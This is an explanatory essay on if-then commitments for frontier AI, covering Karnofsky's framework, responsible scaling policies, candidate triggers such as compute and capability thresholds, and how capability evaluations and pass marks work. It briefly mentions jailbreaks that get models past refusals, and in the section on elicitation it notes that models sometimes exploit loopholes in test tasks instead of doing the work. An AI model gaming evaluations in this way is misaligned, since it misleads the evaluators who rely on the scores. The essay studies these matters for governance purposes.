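# If-then commitments for AI: rules that tighten when models reach set capabilities

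## What an if-then commitment is and what problem it is meant to solve

An if-then commitment is a rule about a future AI model, set before anyone has built the model. If the model has a specified capability, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon to a novice, its developer must have specified safeguards in place, and must not release the model or develop it further until those safeguards are ready. AI companies have written such rules for themselves since 2023, and some lawmakers have tried to build on them.

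If-then commitments are meant to solve a problem of timing. AI systems gain new abilities faster than researchers can gather evidence about the dangers, so a legislature that acts now has to guess. Strict rules written early may target the wrong risks and then remain in force, while rules written late may come after the harm. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science for governments, calls this the "evidence dilemma". Waiting to learn from accidents is a poor solution. During the debate over SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risks, the AI policy publication Transformer pointed out that nobody wants to find out from a real event whether a model can help an amateur cause mass death.

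Lawmakers can pass a transparency rule, which requires a developer to publish or report its safety practices, test results or incidents. Such a rule imposes little burden, and people can support it without agreeing on how dangerous AI is, but it does not require the developer to meet any outside standard. A binding restriction sets an enforceable limit on training, using or releasing a model, but its drafters must decide now which models warrant it. An if-then commitment combines the two approaches. Until a stated condition, called the trigger, is met, the developer must make a plan and test its models, much as it might under a transparency rule. Once the trigger is met, a restriction takes effect.

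An if-then commitment can be voluntary or legally binding, and a company that writes one for itself can also rewrite it. Transformer reported that some people want the commitments to remain voluntary. Others want governments to make companies write commitments and keep them, while leaving the content to the companies, as SB 1047 would have done. A third group wants governments to write the commitments themselves. Transformer took the middle position, arguing that companies under competitive pressure will ignore promises nobody enforces, and that too little is known about dangerous capabilities to put particular triggers into law.

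### Karnofsky's definition, and his interests

The fullest early account is *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace by Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist and AI safety researcher. In its general form, the commitment is that a developer whose model has some capability X must have a matching set of safeguards Y working, and will delay deployment or development if necessary to have Y ready in time. The delay clause matters because without it, a developer whose safeguards ran late would be in breach of its policy but would not be required to wait.

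Karnofsky has a stake in the subject. In the 2024 paper, he discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic, Daniela Amodei, and that through her he has financial exposure to both Anthropic, whose policies he discusses, and OpenAI. He joined Anthropic in January 2025, four months after the paper came out. Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*, reported that he was working on the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of if-then commitments, and that he had sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky takes significant responsibility for the revision of that policy that Anthropic published in February 2026. An undated Harvard profile, the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*, lists him as a member of technical staff at Anthropic who focuses on the policy's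 design. Amodei remains president and also chairs the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, 2026 to sell shares to the public.

This is a reason to examine closely where the design leaves a judgment to the developer. It does not make the argument wrong, and parts of the 2024 paper go against a developer's interest.

### A worked example

Most of the 2024 paper works through one example commitment. Karnofsky invented it so that commercial and legal considerations would not obscure it, though it overlaps heavily with frameworks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already published.

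Karnofsky starts from the risk that AI could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make one that could kill on a large scale, and fewer still have both the expertise and the desire to do so. A model that could stand in for an expert adviser would remove that protection, because anyone with access to the model would in effect have the adviser. Karnofsky offered this as a hypothesis, and in 2024 he thought the best models probably fell short of that capability. Models have since come closer to it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025, after testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

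Karnofsky calls the rule's trigger a "tripwire". The rule takes effect if a model can interactively advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. His notes specify that this person probably has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no deep expertise in the field. A "substantial" chance might be anything above 10 percent. He leaves open how much damage counts as catastrophic, but offers the losses from Covid-19 as one point of reference. All of these figures are policy choices. If the threshold were 50 percent, for example, a model could be more capable without triggering the rule.

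The example calls for two safeguards because either alone would leave a gap. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users have found "jailbreaks", patterns of dialogue that get a model to comply anyway. The commitment therefore allows the developer to deploy the model only in ways that would make a determined person reliably fail to get the advice. But even perfect refusals would not help if someone stole the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, because the thief could remove the refusal training. So the developer must also store the model where a terrorist would be highly unlikely to get it. The same reasoning is also an argument against publishing the weights of such a model. Karnofsky sees a case for a commitment not to publish them but does not settle on one, because openly released models have large benefits that a rule would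 have to account for.

Both safeguards are results the developer must achieve by whatever method it chooses, so someone has to judge whether it has succeeded. For deployment, Karnofsky points to "red teaming", in which a dedicated team, possibly from outside the company, tries to break the protections and certifies them only if it fails. For the weights, he points to guidelines from RAND, a research institute, on the level of security needed against different kinds of attacker.

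The last part of the commitment is a halt. A developer that cannot put the safeguards in place should not deploy the model or even store it. Because a finished model has to sit on some server, a developer without adequate security would have to stop before finishing it. Karnofsky therefore says the commitment probably means pausing further development once there are warning signs that the trigger is near. For the same reason, he allows for a buffer, a deliberate gap between the level at which the rule takes effect and the level thought to be dangerous. Tests would then trigger the safeguards when the capability seemed close, before it was plainly there.

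### The compromise

The design has political appeal because, Karnofsky argues, people can accept the same commitment even if they disagree about when a model will have the capability in the example. People who think such a model could appear at any moment can expect important safeguards soon, while those who think it will take a very long time, or will never happen, can expect the commitment to require little beyond running tests.

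Karnofsky does not spell out the arithmetic, but it is simple. Over a given period, let *c* be the cost of testing, *S* the cost of the safeguards, and *p* the probability a person assigns to the trigger going off. For that person, the expected cost of the rule is *c* + *pS*. A skeptic who puts *p* at 1 percent expects to pay only slightly more than the cost of testing. Someone who puts *p* at 60 percent thinks the safeguards will more likely than not come into force within the period, which is what that person wants. The skeptic would fight an unconditional rule, because it would mean paying *S* for certain. The two sides can agree on the if-then rule because they disagree about *p*, just as two people with different forecasts can both be happy with the same bet.

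*ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*, a forum post from autumn 2023, already argued that even people who think the risk is very small should be able to agree on warning signs that would justify stronger precautions or a pause. Transformer calls the approach "worldview-agnostic" because development continues unhindered if the dangerous capabilities never appear.

That is true only if the parties agree on the trigger, which takes more than setting aside their disagreement about dates. A skeptic has to grant that the capability would be dangerous if it did appear and that the safeguards would do enough good to justify their drawbacks. Karnofsky concedes that some people consider any such weighing in advance useless. The parties also have to agree on a level, and their old disagreement can easily resurface here, with the worried side pressing for a low threshold and the doubtful side for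 a high one. A later note on the 2023 forum post says that nobody turned out to know how to write a policy that would predictably avoid being either far too aggressive or very weak.

The bargain also depends on the test being accurate and honestly run. Strictly, the *p* in the sum is the chance that a test reports a crossing, which differs from the chance that the capability exists. If the test has a wide buffer or gives repeated false alarms, the skeptic pays for safeguards before the danger exists, while a test that misses the capability leaves the worried party without safeguards. Karnofsky thought it would probably never be possible to rule out entirely that a model had a triggering capability. The company running the test also often has a conflict of interest, because it would pay for the safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, reports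 that Anthropic said it rewrote its policy in 2026 partly because crossing the higher thresholds would have triggered such costly measures that the company had an incentive not to declare them crossed.

Security against determined thieves and protection against jailbreaks both take a long time to prepare. If a model reaches the dangerous capability before they are ready, the developer can only halt, which is the most expensive part of the commitment and the hardest to keep while competitors carry on. Karnofsky warned in 2024 that the commitments might not be well enough developed if extremely dangerous capabilities came within a few years. Legislation also takes time. Transformer imagined a case where lawmakers start work only when a trigger goes off and then need another 24 months, and concluded that they should set up the framework beforehand.

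### Where the idea came from

The design grew out of work in 2023 at METR, a nonprofit, then called ARC Evals, that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Karnofsky collaborated on it. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (September 26, 2023) defined a responsible scaling policy as a developer's statement of what level of capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions continuing to deploy or scale up its models would be too dangerous until those protections improve. METR expected voluntary policies to be insufficient and offered them as a first step that concerned companies could take on their own. A forum copy of the post, *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Practices*, describes them as a testbed for later standards, third-party audits and regulation.

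METR's post also allowed an exception. A developer could keep scaling if it judged the risk from its rivals' continued scaling unacceptable and had exhausted other remedies, but it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Karnofsky's 2026 post says the scheme was meant to give companies an urgent reason to build safeguards, to try out practices that regulation could later require, and to build a shared understanding of the risks. He writes that a large voluntary pause was never a core goal. Readers of the 2023 definition had some reason to expect one, since it referred directly to conditions under which continuing would be too dangerous, and he accepts that Anthropic bears responsibility for the impression that its own policy was a promise to pause unilaterally.

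Companies took up the idea quickly. Anthropic published its policy the same month and, in the announcement, credited ARC Evals with originating the framework that inspired it. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's announcement of the 2026 revision, describes the principle of the original policy as "conditional, or if-then, commitments". The British government put "responsible capability scaling" on the program of its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework that December.

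Karnofsky credits the name "if-then commitments" to an earlier paper. In the same period, researchers took up the wider question of how to prepare for AI risks. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, brought together some of the best-known researchers in the field, from China as well as North America and Britain. It was posted in October 2023 and published in *Science* on May 20, 2024.

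That same month, in connection with the AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed voluntary commitments on the same pattern. They included Meta, Mistral and xAI, which were known for releasing open models. According to the text Karnofsky quotes, each company agreed to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, to assess whether its models had breached those thresholds or were close to doing so, and to explain how it would keep the risks below them. If no mitigation could do this, the company would not develop or deploy the model. The companies were to have frameworks ready by the next summit, in France in early 2025.

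The Seoul text uses a level of risk as its threshold, whereas the trigger in Karnofsky's example is something a model can do. This difference matters for everything built on the Seoul text. A company may proceed if it assesses that the risk remaining after its safeguards stays below the threshold. The company sets the threshold and makes the assessment, though it is expected to seek input from "trusted actors", including home governments "as appropriate".

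### The path Karnofsky projected

In September 2024 Karnofsky sketched how voluntary commitments could become law, offering the dates as an example. Over the next one to two years, more institutions would publish such commitments. Government AI safety institutes might advise on where to set the triggers, while companies that already had policies would put them into practice and revise them as they learned what was workable. Starting between autumn 2025 and autumn 2026, the emphasis would shift toward formal industry standards and outside audits of whether companies were keeping their commitments. Once the practices were mature enough for formal standards, "imaginably as soon as two or so years from now", policymakers could write regulations based on the commitments that had proved practical.

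Karnofsky thought it was too early in 2024 for governments to prescribe particular commitments, because evaluators did not yet know how to run the tests well and many of the safeguards were still experimental. But he did not think companies could be left to regulate themselves for long. Voluntary promises would not stop them from racing toward large commercial opportunities, and as a capability became cheaper to produce, developers who had promised nothing would be able to produce it too. He wrote that governments should eventually regulate AI developers more strictly than the developers would regulate themselves.

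## Choosing the trigger: compute, capability, estimated risk or incidents

A government that wants to turn company commitments into law must first choose the trigger. Karnofsky's example uses something a model can do, and the Seoul companies agreed to use a level of risk. Legislators have mostly chosen the amount of computation that goes into training a model, because they can write it into a statute as a number.

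Four tests help compare the candidate triggers. A trigger should track danger, so that the rule covers the models that could do great harm and no others. People outside the company should be able to tell whether a model has met it. It should fire early enough for the safeguards to matter. It should also be hard for a developer to avoid the trigger while building an equally dangerous model.

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) ask similar questions in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. The report advises starting from the rule's purpose, then asking when the trigger quantity becomes known, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can verify it. On verification, it cites New York, where companies decided for themselves whether an AI rule covered them. Many published nothing, and outsiders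 could not tell whether those companies were exempt or breaking the rule.

Headcount and number of users, two familiar ways of deciding whom a law covers, do badly on these tests. A headcount threshold would exempt small companies that build powerful models, such as China's DeepSeek, and cover large firms that are only experimenting with AI. The number of users is a better guide to how much a failure would disrupt society, and the European Union already regulates online platforms more strictly once they have 45 million monthly users there. But nobody can count a model's users before its release, and the developer of an openly released model may never know the number.

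### Compute

A compute threshold applies to models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations. That is just over the threshold in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk" and gives its provider extra duties. In the US, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which is no longer in force, set a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and required only reporting.

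A compute trigger can apply earlier than any other, because developers budget computation before training begins. Compute is also fairly easy to check, since there are established methods for counting it and the data center's operator could in principle confirm the total. However, regulators currently rely on developers' self-reported figures (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026).

The link between compute and danger is much weaker. Different kinds of model need very different amounts of computation, and a small, specialized model can matter a great deal for biology. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) concerns ESM3, a protein-design model trained with about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU threshold. The European Commission could still place ESM3 under the stricter duties, but only by a separate decision about that model.

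A fixed compute threshold also goes out of date in two ways. As training methods improve, developers need less computation to reach a given capability, so the rule starts to miss some models that can do what worried its drafters. If the requirement halved every year, for example, a model equal to one that took 10^25 operations in 2023 would take about 1.25 × 10^24 in 2026 and would fall below the threshold. Meanwhile, developers keep spending more on computation, so the rule comes to cover many models that are nowhere near the frontier.

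Developers can also move computation from training to use. A model can become more capable without further training if it produces many answers and keeps the best, or reasons for longer before answering. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that computes more heavily after training. Neither the EU threshold nor the former American one counts that later computation. Citing earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos, Ansari lists three other ways to stay below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, and expanding a smaller model into a larger one.

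### The dispute over the EU line

By mid-2025 the EU's threshold already looked outdated. Bertuzzi (2025), a reporter for the regulatory news service MLex, wrote that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies. Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported revising it and adding a rebuttal mechanism, which would let a provider argue that its model did not belong in the stricter class. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, without reopening the whole law, and it planned to brief member states that September.

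The Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold in April 2026. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably cross it within months. One recommendation was to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically, since the Act has no formula for adjusting it automatically. On August 2, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. In September, Ansari still listed 10^25 as the threshold in force.

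The right compute threshold depends on what it is meant to identify. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains that the Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Under that definition, the threshold ought to rise as the most advanced models improve. But a model that can guide a novice through making a weapon is still dangerous after better models exist. If the purpose is to catch such models, the threshold has reason to fall as training them takes less compute, and a tenfold increase would exempt more of them. Because the two purposes push the threshold in opposite directions, a single compute figure cannot serve both for long.

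### Capability

A capability threshold avoids this problem by naming the dangerous ability itself. Companies had written several such thresholds by late 2024 but had published little explanation of how they chose them. Karnofsky (2024) tried to supply the missing reasoning in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*.

His first criterion is a plausible account of how the capability would lead to harm if a developer deployed the model widely without special protections. The second is that those protections are difficult to put in place. If an easy measure would remove the risk, the developer should take it, and no elaborate conditional rule is needed.

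The potential damage must also be very large, which Karnofsky defines as a nontrivial likelihood of losses above $100 billion or a substantial likelihood of losses above $10 billion. He counts only the damage that would remain after society had responded. Fraud may fail this test, because banks would react to the first incidents by investing in better detection, perhaps using the same AI. The last two criteria are that the capability must be described precisely enough to guide the design of a test, and that it might appear relatively soon.

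This produced six candidates. Two concern chemical and biological weapons: advising a nonexpert well enough that they could produce and release one that does catastrophic damage, and helping a moderately resourced state program deploy far more damaging ones. Two concern cyberattacks: dramatically boosting a moderately resourced state program, and finding or exploiting valuable new software vulnerabilities much faster. The other two are greatly increasing how much persuasion a given sum of money can buy, and automating or dramatically accelerating AI research. He kept the list short partly by using one capability to represent others. AI research, for example, serves as a warning sign for autonomous research in other fields. He called the list a sketch, and none of the six rested on an in-depth public analysis of the threat.

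Such a description is hard to turn into a pass mark. The company policies that Karnofsky quotes use phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance" and "significantly enabling a non-expert". Suppose that 5 percent of novices complete a harmless task of similar difficulty using the internet, and 15 percent do so with a model's help. The model has tripled their success rate, which sounds meaningful, but 85 percent still fail, so a company could describe the improvement as modest. Two honest evaluators could therefore disagree about whether the model meets the policies' wording, even though it exceeds the figure in Karnofsky's earlier example, where a chance above 10 percent might count as substantial.

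Whether a model reaches a risk threshold also depends on what it is compared with. Anthropic's policy at the time measured added risk against "today's baseline", such as search engines and textbooks. Google's compared the model with "other means" and set no date for that comparison. If other means include rival models already on sale, each new release may add little to what a novice can get elsewhere. No developer would then reach the threshold, even as novices became steadily more dangerous.

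Karnofsky proposes writing down a "limit eval" for each capability, meaning the hardest relevant test that someone could run within a year or so. For biological weapons, the model might have to guide an amateur from start to finish through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. If it succeeds, the developer should assume that the dangerous capability may well be present, because no harder practical test remains to show otherwise. Tests that are easier to run can then cover steps that any model would need to pass the limit eval. Failing one of those steps is evidence that the model is still below the threshold, but passing one does little to show that the model has reached it.

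Capability is therefore much more closely tied to the danger than compute is, and a description of it should stay useful for longer if the baseline is fixed. However, a capability trigger acts later. Although a developer can forecast what a model will be able to do, it can't test the model until the model exists. By then the developer has spent the money and may be using the model internally. Outsiders can repeat the test if they have access and know how the developer ran it. Without that access, the result depends largely on the tasks and pass mark the developer chose.

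### Estimated risk

The argument for a trigger based on estimated risk is that the same capability can be tolerable in one setting but not in another, depending on how many people would misuse it and how well the safeguards work. Society, or a regulator on its behalf, would decide what probability of harm to accept, and specialists would use that limit to work out what capability a model may have.

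As a simplified example, let *R* be the highest acceptable probability per year that a model causes a catastrophic biological attack, *n* the number of serious attempts per year by people who seek the model's help, *s* the share of those attempts that safeguards block, and *p* the amount by which the model raises an attacker's chance of success. When these probabilities are small, *R* is roughly *n* × (1 − *s*) × *p*. Suppose a government sets *R* at 1 in 1,000 and expects two attempts a year. With no safeguards, the capability threshold is *p* = 1 in 2,000. With safeguards that block 95 percent of attempts, the threshold rises to 1 in 100.

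The numbers here are invented, and real ones would be hard to find. If the true number of attempts is 20 a year, the second threshold falls to 1 in 1,000, and if there is one attempt every five years, it rises to 1 in 10. The threshold therefore varies a hundredfold depending on a guess about how often people attempt mass murder. Testing cannot settle the matter either, because the probabilities are too small for a study of realistic size to measure. If 50 novices try a stand-in task with a model's help and all fail, the true success rate could still be nearly 6 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

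Nuclear engineers have made estimates of this kind since the 1970s. They break a reactor accident into smaller failures, give each a probability and combine the results. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, explains why this method transfers badly to AI. The method assumes that engineers can list the ways a system might fail, but a general-purpose model works in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error. Experts also disagree about which chains of events could lead to catastrophe and how probable each step is. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for "state of the art" risk modeling without defining it. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major regulatory framework has stated in measurable terms what risk is acceptable, or how anyone could verify that a system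 stays within it.

Some people want to use risk estimates as triggers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a monthly ceiling on risk. The period matters because a ceiling of 0.1 percent a month would permit about 1.2 percent over a year. In his own economic model of an AI takeoff, Gan tries two starting values for the probability of catastrophe at full speed, 25 percent and 75 percent. Trying both is reasonable in an economic model, but a regulator would have to settle on an estimate to decide whether the ceiling has been breached.

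The obvious way for a developer to stay below a risk ceiling is to choose favorable assumptions, which outsiders would struggle to prove wrong. Risk estimates look more useful for setting capability thresholds in advance. If public authorities argued openly about *R*, *n* and *s* and then published a threshold, developers would have to comply with it and could not recalculate the risk for each new model.

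### Incidents

An incident trigger imposes stricter duties after something goes wrong. It requires no forecasting, and lawmakers find it easier to act on a harm that has already happened. The drawback is that the duties would come too late if the first incident were a catastrophe.

The objection is weaker if the trigger is an early step toward harm. Gomez and Machado's *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* sets out eight criteria for officials to apply in order. Officials first ask whether AI was a cause and whether the case is out of scope, as military use is. They then check a short list of events that call for immediate escalation before anyone has confirmed harm, including help with chemical or biological weapons, theft of a model's weights and a developer's loss of control over a model. For other events, they ask whether the event is part of a pattern, how severe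 the harm is on a five-level scale, whether containing it requires several countries, and whether it does irreversible damage abroad. A near miss can justify an alert if it exposes a weakness that other developers may share.

This proposal concerns cooperation between governments, but the same list could also trigger duties for a developer. Gomez and Machado compared their criteria with the EU AI Act and with SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, and found three ways escalation rules can miss incidents. Some rules apply only once harm is confirmed, but the developer that first notices stolen weights may never see that harm. Others assess events one at a time, so they can't catch manipulation or psychological harm that shows up only across many cases. Some also rely on legal tests that officials cannot apply quickly, such as whether an incident infringed EU law protecting fundamental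 rights.

Incident triggers depend heavily on who can detect incidents. According to Gomez and Machado, some state influence campaigns left no signal in any developer's systems, and only intelligence agencies and journalists detected them. Reporting is incomplete in other fields too, even where the law requires it. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of adverse reactions to vaccines. A developer whose own report would bring stricter rules into force has an extra reason not to look hard for incidents. Incident triggers are probably best as a backstop for dangers that the drafters of the other triggers did not foresee.

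### Capability indexes and the cost of compliance

The research group Epoch AI combines each model's results on many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post from November, proposes using this score as a trigger. Companies would have to devote a quarter of their compute to safety by the time models reach 205 points, and the share would rise with further progress.

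Both numbers come from analogies with nuclear power. The 25 percent is based on the share of capital cost that goes to safety at many nuclear plants, about 20 to 30 percent. For the score, ptd compares the roughly $700 billion in damage from Chernobyl with the $3 billion to $6 billion from the 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which ptd treats as arguably the most damaging AI attack so far. ptd also assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points, because 5 points used to correspond to a doubling of the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. A rise from 169 to 205 is 36 points, or 7.2 doublings, which multiplies the danger by about 147 and would raise damage of $4.8 billion to about $700 billion.

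The author concedes that this is heavily simplified and inaccurate. The damage from one theft is weak evidence of how danger grows with a test score. The trigger would also come late because, according to one forecast cited in the post, AI that outperforms top human experts arrives at 210 points. The author defends the demand as something companies might accept and as a precedent for stronger measures.

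The consequence would still be large by present standards. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that safety work took about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute in one week of July 2026. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also suggests 25 percent for safety, in one of its options, but pairs it with a minimum of 70 percent for serving outside customers. If both minimums apply to the same total, only 5 percent is left for everything else, including research on more capable models. A quarter of research compute would be far less than a quarter of all compute, so such a rule has to specify which total it applies to. Someone also has to check how the compute is divided. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan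 to give outside evaluators access to such data.

Outsiders can calculate an index score for any model they can test, which is an advantage over a company's private evaluation. But a general score averages many abilities, so a biology model could be dangerous despite a low score. A developer could also keep a high-scoring model in-house, where outsiders cannot test it.

Another option is to wait until a law is cheap to comply with. Under the "automatability trigger" in LawAI's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, legislators pass a safety law now, but it takes effect only when AI can do much of the work of complying with it. The paper's sample clause is for a hypothetical law against exporting neural networks with certain risky capabilities. The law would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce finds that an automated system can tell which networks it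 covers. The system must wrongly flag at most 1 percent of the networks the law doesn't cover and miss at most 1 percent of those it does. It must also cost at most $10,000 per evaluation, be available to all affected firms on fair terms and produce a summary that a person can review.

The review matters because even a 1 percent error rate can produce many false alarms. If the law covers 1 network in 1,000, the system will wrongly flag about 10 networks for each one it flags correctly.

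LawAI presents the trigger as a trade in which people who want regulation agree to wait and their opponents commit to it in advance. Neither side has to guess a date. AI that can automate compliance is presumably quite advanced, and weaker systems probably pose less risk, so the law should arrive at about the time it is needed. This reasoning holds only for dangers that grow with general ability. The article's two authors, who usually disagree about regulation, admit that some risks may emerge well before compliance becomes cheap. They also note that nothing in the sample clause forces the Secretary to make the finding that triggers the law, so a hostile administration could postpone it indefinitely. Automation also lowers the cost of paperwork and testing but does little about the cost of holding back a profitable model, which is the part of an if-then commitment that companies have most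 reason to resist.

### Combining compute and capability

None of these triggers passes all four tests.

| Trigger | Tied to the danger? | Visible to outsiders? | Early enough? | Hard to game? | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Loosely | Partly; data centers could confirm developers' figures | Yes, before training | No; developers can shift computation to later use | Badly |
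| Capability | Closely | Only with access to the model | Usually after training | Depends on who sets the test | Well, with a fixed baseline |
| Estimated risk | Closely, if the estimate is sound | Poorly | Possibly, as a forecast | No; assumptions can decide the result | Needs regular new estimates |
| Incidents | Closely | Unevenly | Often not, except for near misses and early steps | No; companies can underreport | Well, if definitions keep up |
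| Capability index | Loosely | Yes, for released models | Depends on the chosen score | Partly; developers can train for the tests | Needs new tests as models master old ones |
| Automatability | Indirectly | Yes, if officials publish their findings | Uncertain | No; officials can delay | Works once |

Drafters often use compute and capability triggers together because their strengths are nearly opposite. Developers whose models exceed a compute threshold must test them, and what they must do next depends on the capabilities they find. A startup that trains a small model can tell immediately from its compute that it has no obligations. A developer above the threshold has to test for particular dangers, but it does not need the costly safeguards until it finds one. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that a compute threshold, if lawmakers use one at all, may work best as this kind of first filter,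 and they warn against using it alone.

But two filters in a row compound their errors, because both have to catch a dangerous model. If the compute line catches 90 percent of dangerous models and the capability test recognizes 80 percent of those, the rule catches 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 percent. Better tests don't help with a model like ESM3, which falls below the compute line and is never tested. The same goes for a small model that learned from a larger one's outputs, or one that becomes dangerous only after another company adds tools and memory. Lowering the compute line would catch more of these models, but it would also mean testing many harmless ones.

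Adding another way for a model to come under the rule helps more. Under the AI Act, the Commission can designate a model below the 10^25 compute threshold on other grounds, such as its capabilities, the size of its training data or its number of business users, and a scientific panel can alert the Commission to models the threshold misses. But the panel can only flag models it knows about, and a company may use a new model internally for months before anyone outside learns what it can do.

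## Testing whether a model has crossed the line

A capability threshold describes what a person could do with a model's help, but a developer has to judge from test results whether its model has reached that threshold. Researchers call a test for a dangerous or strategically important ability a capability evaluation. Getting from the test to the threshold takes several steps of reasoning. Karnofsky's example of a model that advises a novice on a biological weapon shows those steps well because nobody can test that ability directly.

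### From the threat to a score

In the ideal experiment, evaluators would recruit many people with no relevant expertise, give them money, time, basic equipment and the model, and tell them to produce and release the weapon. A control group would get everything except the model. The success rates would show how dangerous a novice with the model is and how much of that danger comes from the model. Karnofsky describes this experiment because every practical test is a substitute for it. Nobody can run it, most obviously because it would mean making and releasing a real weapon.

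The closest substitute is a laboratory study that keeps the novices and the control group but replaces the weapon with something harmless that poses similar difficulties. Such a study is expensive and slow.

Researchers can also put a human expert in the model's place. One group of novices exchanges messages with the expert while working, and another group works alone. Researchers learn which steps are hardest, when advice helps most and whether the threat is realistic, though not how any particular model would perform. If novices fail even with the expert's help, a model that is no better than the expert is less of a worry. Evaluators can also use the messages for a quicker test, in which they put a participant's question to a model and compare its answer with the expert's.

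Most evaluations in 2024 were even simpler. A model answered questions about chemistry or biology, or helped a person answer them. Evaluators deliberately make these tests easier than the real task, because a model that does worse on them than a person working without AI can hardly serve as an expert adviser. A good score is much weaker evidence that a model could fill that role.

Once evaluators have chosen a task, they try to get the best performance they can out of the model, because a determined user would do the same. This is called elicitation, and it can involve better prompts, further training or extra tools. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how this is done for a test of software skills. METR first uses a small set of practice tasks to choose the software that connects the model to its tools and to fix failures unrelated to ability. It then tests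 the model on a separate, larger set, so that tuning the set-up to the practice tasks does not inflate the score. The model attempts each task six times, for about 1,000 attempts in all. Reviewers look for attempts in which the model exploited a loophole instead of doing the work, and they check whether it had a large enough computing budget. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

The score can still be wrong in either direction. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. A model that has memorized similar tasks from its training data looks more capable, so evaluators try to keep their tasks and solutions off the public web.

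The last step is to judge whether the test results mean the model has crossed the line. If a model answers 62 percent of a set of virology questions correctly, for example, someone still has to judge whether a novice using it would have a 10 percent chance of making a weapon. That requires estimating how much of the work the questions cover, how much a novice would lose by misunderstanding good answers, and how much a more persistent user would gain. Usually the developer makes this judgment about its own model.

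### Where to set the pass mark

Because the score is only a proxy, any pass mark will produce false alarms, in which a harmless model scores above the mark and its developer pays for safeguards it did not need. It will also produce misses, in which a dangerous model scores below the mark and is released without safeguards.

In a hypothetical case, evaluators test 100 models over several years. Twenty are dangerous, though nobody knows which at the time. The dangerous models tend to score higher than the other 80, but the two groups' scores overlap.

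| Score that triggers safeguards | Dangerous models caught | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| 60 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 40 | 19 | 1 | 32 |

The model that scored 62 would trigger the safeguards at a mark of 60 but not at 80. Lowering the mark from 80 to 60 prevents six misses and causes ten more false alarms. Lowering it again to 40 prevents only three more misses and causes another 20 false alarms.

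The best mark depends on what each kind of error costs. If a false alarm wastes $100 million and a miss does $5 billion of harm on average, the errors cost $50.2 billion in total at a mark of 80, $21.2 billion at 60 and $8.2 billion at 40, so the lowest mark is best. If a miss does only $500 million of harm, the totals are $5.2 billion, $3.2 billion and $3.7 billion, so the middle mark is best. Virologists and test designers can estimate how many models fall on each side of a mark, but they have no special authority on how much harm society should risk to spare a company an unnecessary expense. The company has a conflict of interest that pushes it toward a high mark.

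If evaluators believe that danger begins at a score of about 80 and set the mark at 60, they have a buffer of 20 points. This allows for tests that understate a model's ability and for improvements between tests. But if poor elicitation hid 10 points of ability and better tools later add another 10, a model that scored 59 is already at 79, just below the estimated danger point. A wider buffer would catch more dangerous models but also raise more false alarms. Reducing both errors at once requires a test that separates dangerous from harmless models more cleanly.

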